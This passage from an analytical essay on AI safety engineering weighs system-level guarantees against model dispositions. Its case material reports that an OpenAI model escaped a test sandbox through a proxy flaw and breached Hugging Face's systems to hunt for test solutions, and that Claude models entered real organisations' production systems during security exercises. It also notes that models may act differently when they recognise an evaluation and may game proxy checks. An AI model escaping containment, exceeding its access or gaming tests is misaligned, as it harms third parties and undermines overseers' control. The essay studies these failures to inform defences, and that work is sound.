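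Neither 50% nor 10% is the right requirement, because the number of false claims depends on how many the model approves. Let a be the share it approves, and suppose the number of false claims settles at 20 + 160a, which is 100 when a is one half. The shop needs

100 × a × (20 + 160a) ≤ 1,000

which holds for a up to about 0.195. The requirement is then an approval rate of at most 19.5%. The algebra is easy, but the shop would have to know how its customers will respond to a model that it hasn't yet installed.

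Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the environment model contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the proof cover all of them, which avoids having to predict what each person will do. A larger set can make the derived requirement stricter. If the shop allows for any number of false claims, the only safe approval rate is zero. Seshia and colleagues warn that models which allow too many behaviours produce so many spurious alarms that verification becomes useless.

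Seshia and colleagues propose applying the backward calculation to the environment instead. Engineers would work out what the system must assume about its surroundings to be safe, choosing assumptions that the system can check while it runs. The shop could count disputed payments and suspicious claims, and stop automatic refunds when either number leaves its expected range. These checks catch violations of the assumptions engineers listed, but not of assumptions they made without noticing.

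A capable component's own actions may also make an assumption false. Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox. The model exploited an unknown flaw in the sandbox's package-registry proxy, reached the internet, and compromised the AI company Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test's solutions. The evaluators had assumed that the sandbox was isolated. Any requirement derived from that assumption would not have covered attacks on other companies, because an isolated model can't carry them out.

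### Conditions that nobody can write as a formula

A requirement may be easy to state but have no specification, because the interface carries too little information. In Jackson's example, the owner of a lift wants the software to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't tell which passenger pressed which button, so no software can comply unless the equipment is improved.

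A faithful summary is hard to specify for the opposite reason. Suppose a language model summarises contracts for a company's managers. The interface carries both the contract and the summary, so no information is missing, but nobody has a formula for "faithful". The company could check that every name and number in the summary also appears in the contract, but the summary "Acme may cancel before 2030" would pass that check even if the contract says that Acme may not cancel before 2030.

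Such substitutes get worse when developers train models to satisfy them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a measure may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. A model rewarded for summaries that pass the name-and-number check could learn to copy names and numbers and neglect what the contract says about them.

The company could also train a second network to judge summaries and require that judge(contract, summary) = yes. This is a legitimate interface predicate, so engineers can derive and enforce conditions that contain it. Dalrymple and colleagues include specifications with such learned parts among their options. However, the proof then establishes only that the judge outputs yes, and someone still has to show that its verdicts match those of careful readers. Krentsel and colleagues object that a judge trained on people's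 past decisions may match all of them and still diverge from people's judgment on new cases.

Sometimes the surrounding system lets the requirement avoid the word that is hard to define. If the company uses the summaries only to route contracts to one of five departments, the derived requirement is that each contract reach the right department. A poor summary is acceptable if it names the right department, and a tester can count the errors. The distance rule helps the designer of a pedestrian detector in the same way. This approach no longer works when managers read the summaries and use them to make decisions that nobody has listed.

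### One model in thousands of systems

Customers put a general-purpose language model into thousands of surrounding systems, and each system yields a requirement of its own. Write A₁(x) for the outputs that are acceptable in the first system when the model's input is x, and A₂(x) for those acceptable in the second. If the same input can occur in both, the model's output must lie in

A₁(x) ∩ A₂(x)

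and this set may be empty. Suppose two factories use the model to read sensor reports. In one, the scaffold treats an empty reply as an order to close a valve, and in the other it treats an empty reply as an order to leave the valve open. Both valves must close when a report is unreadable. The model must then return nothing in the first factory and something in the second. If the two prompts are identical, no model can satisfy both requirements, however capable it is. A line in each prompt that identifies the factory removes the conflict, provided that the model takes notice of it.

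A model that met every derived requirement would still be unconstrained in uses for which nobody had derived one, such as when people chat with it directly, hobbyists connect it to their e-mail, or companies deploy it without doing the analysis. The same is true when criminals use it, and any requirement derived from a fraudster's system would serve the fraudster's goals.

Harm can also arise from many systems together. If a thousand shops use the same model and it wrongly distrusts the same kind of letter in all of them, some customers will be refused wherever they go, but each shop's property concerns only its own payments. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call for studies of how deployments interact with existing social and economic structures, because assessments of individual systems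 might miss the resulting risks. They also observe that someone can split a harmful task into harmless steps. If a user sends each step to a different company's system, every system may still meet its requirements.

### Should safety belong to the system or to the model?

These gaps have led people to disagree about where safety efforts should go. Some want to define and secure safety at the level of the whole system. Others hold that a capable model also needs good dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave well in situations nobody specified.

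Dalrymple and colleagues propose the most ambitious version of the system-level view. They define a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They expect specifications to be easier to write for a whole system than for its learned parts, and they value that outsiders can inspect and challenge the assumptions. The *Singapore Consensus* has since listed world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities, separately from the task of checking that a specification meets people's needs.

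Narayanan and Kapoor reach a system-level view by considering misuse. A phishing e-mail may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model never sees. Better training can't supply that missing information, so the only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing e-mail is to have it refuse to write any e-mail. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, in e-mail scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

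Leveson argues from accidents that safety is a property of systems, not of components. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light. The people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and scheduled the traffic had each made reasonable decisions given the information they had. Improving any one of those decisions would have left the dangerous combination in place.

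The case for dispositions starts from situations that the analysis left out, where the derived requirement permits anything and what happens depends on the component's own tendencies. Krentsel and colleagues report on three of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models were doing security exercises and had been told that they had no internet access. A partner's test environment was misconfigured, and the models got into the production systems of three real organisations and carried on as if these were part of the exercise. They had no instruction to stop if the environment contradicted what they had been told, but a cautious human tester would probably have stopped anyway.

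Leveson's book has a similar example involving a person. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, taking the control cables with it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, landed safely because he had worried about such an accident and had taught himself to steer with the engines alone, which no procedure required. Leveson also notes that operators sometimes avert accidents by departing from their instructions, and that such operators are unreliable but safe.

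Supporters of the system-level view have a good reply to both cases. Blocking network access and keeping credentials out of reach would have contained the breaches, and Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After the Windsor accident, investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design, although the manufacturer blamed a baggage handler. The pilot's skill on that flight did not protect passengers on later ones. Dispositions are also hard to verify, because training often carries over poorly to new situations and a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation.

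They can also protect people without a complete list of causes. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that a ship can carry lifeboats even though nobody has predicted every way it might sink. Similarly, the shop can hold refunds for a day before paying them and cap the weekly total. These measures limit losses from errors nobody foresaw, because the shop knows what kind of loss it fears and can interrupt it. A cap on refunds does not help a customer who has been talked out of a valid claim.

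Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the guarantee can include uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so good models must be possible where the danger is greatest. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

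The last answer is the strongest, because training a model to behave well also relies on its behaviour carrying over to situations its developers never tried. The second is weaker, because a dangerous plan needs an accurate picture of only one route to its goal, while a safety proof has to cover every route. The first requires someone to supply a value for ε. The three breaches give a rate of about one in 47,000 runs. If each new run carried that risk independently, there would be about a 5% chance of another 141,006 runs without a breach. People could make that estimate only after the breaches, once they knew which assumption's failures to count.

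The two sides disagree less about particular harms than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents. They accept that models should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, in any context, and that models themselves are worth studying when people rely on them for legal or medical advice. In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for either are unhelpful.

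Krentsel and colleagues draw on both views in their remedy for the Claude breaches. They propose that engineers verify that the test environment is isolated, and add a requirement that the model stop and report when its surroundings contradict its instructions. A scaffold can enforce part of this requirement, for example by ending the run as soon as a connection leaves the sandbox. The rest depends on the model's own judgement, because the model has to notice contradictions that nobody listed in advance. Engineers can write that part down, but they can't express it as a condition on interface events.
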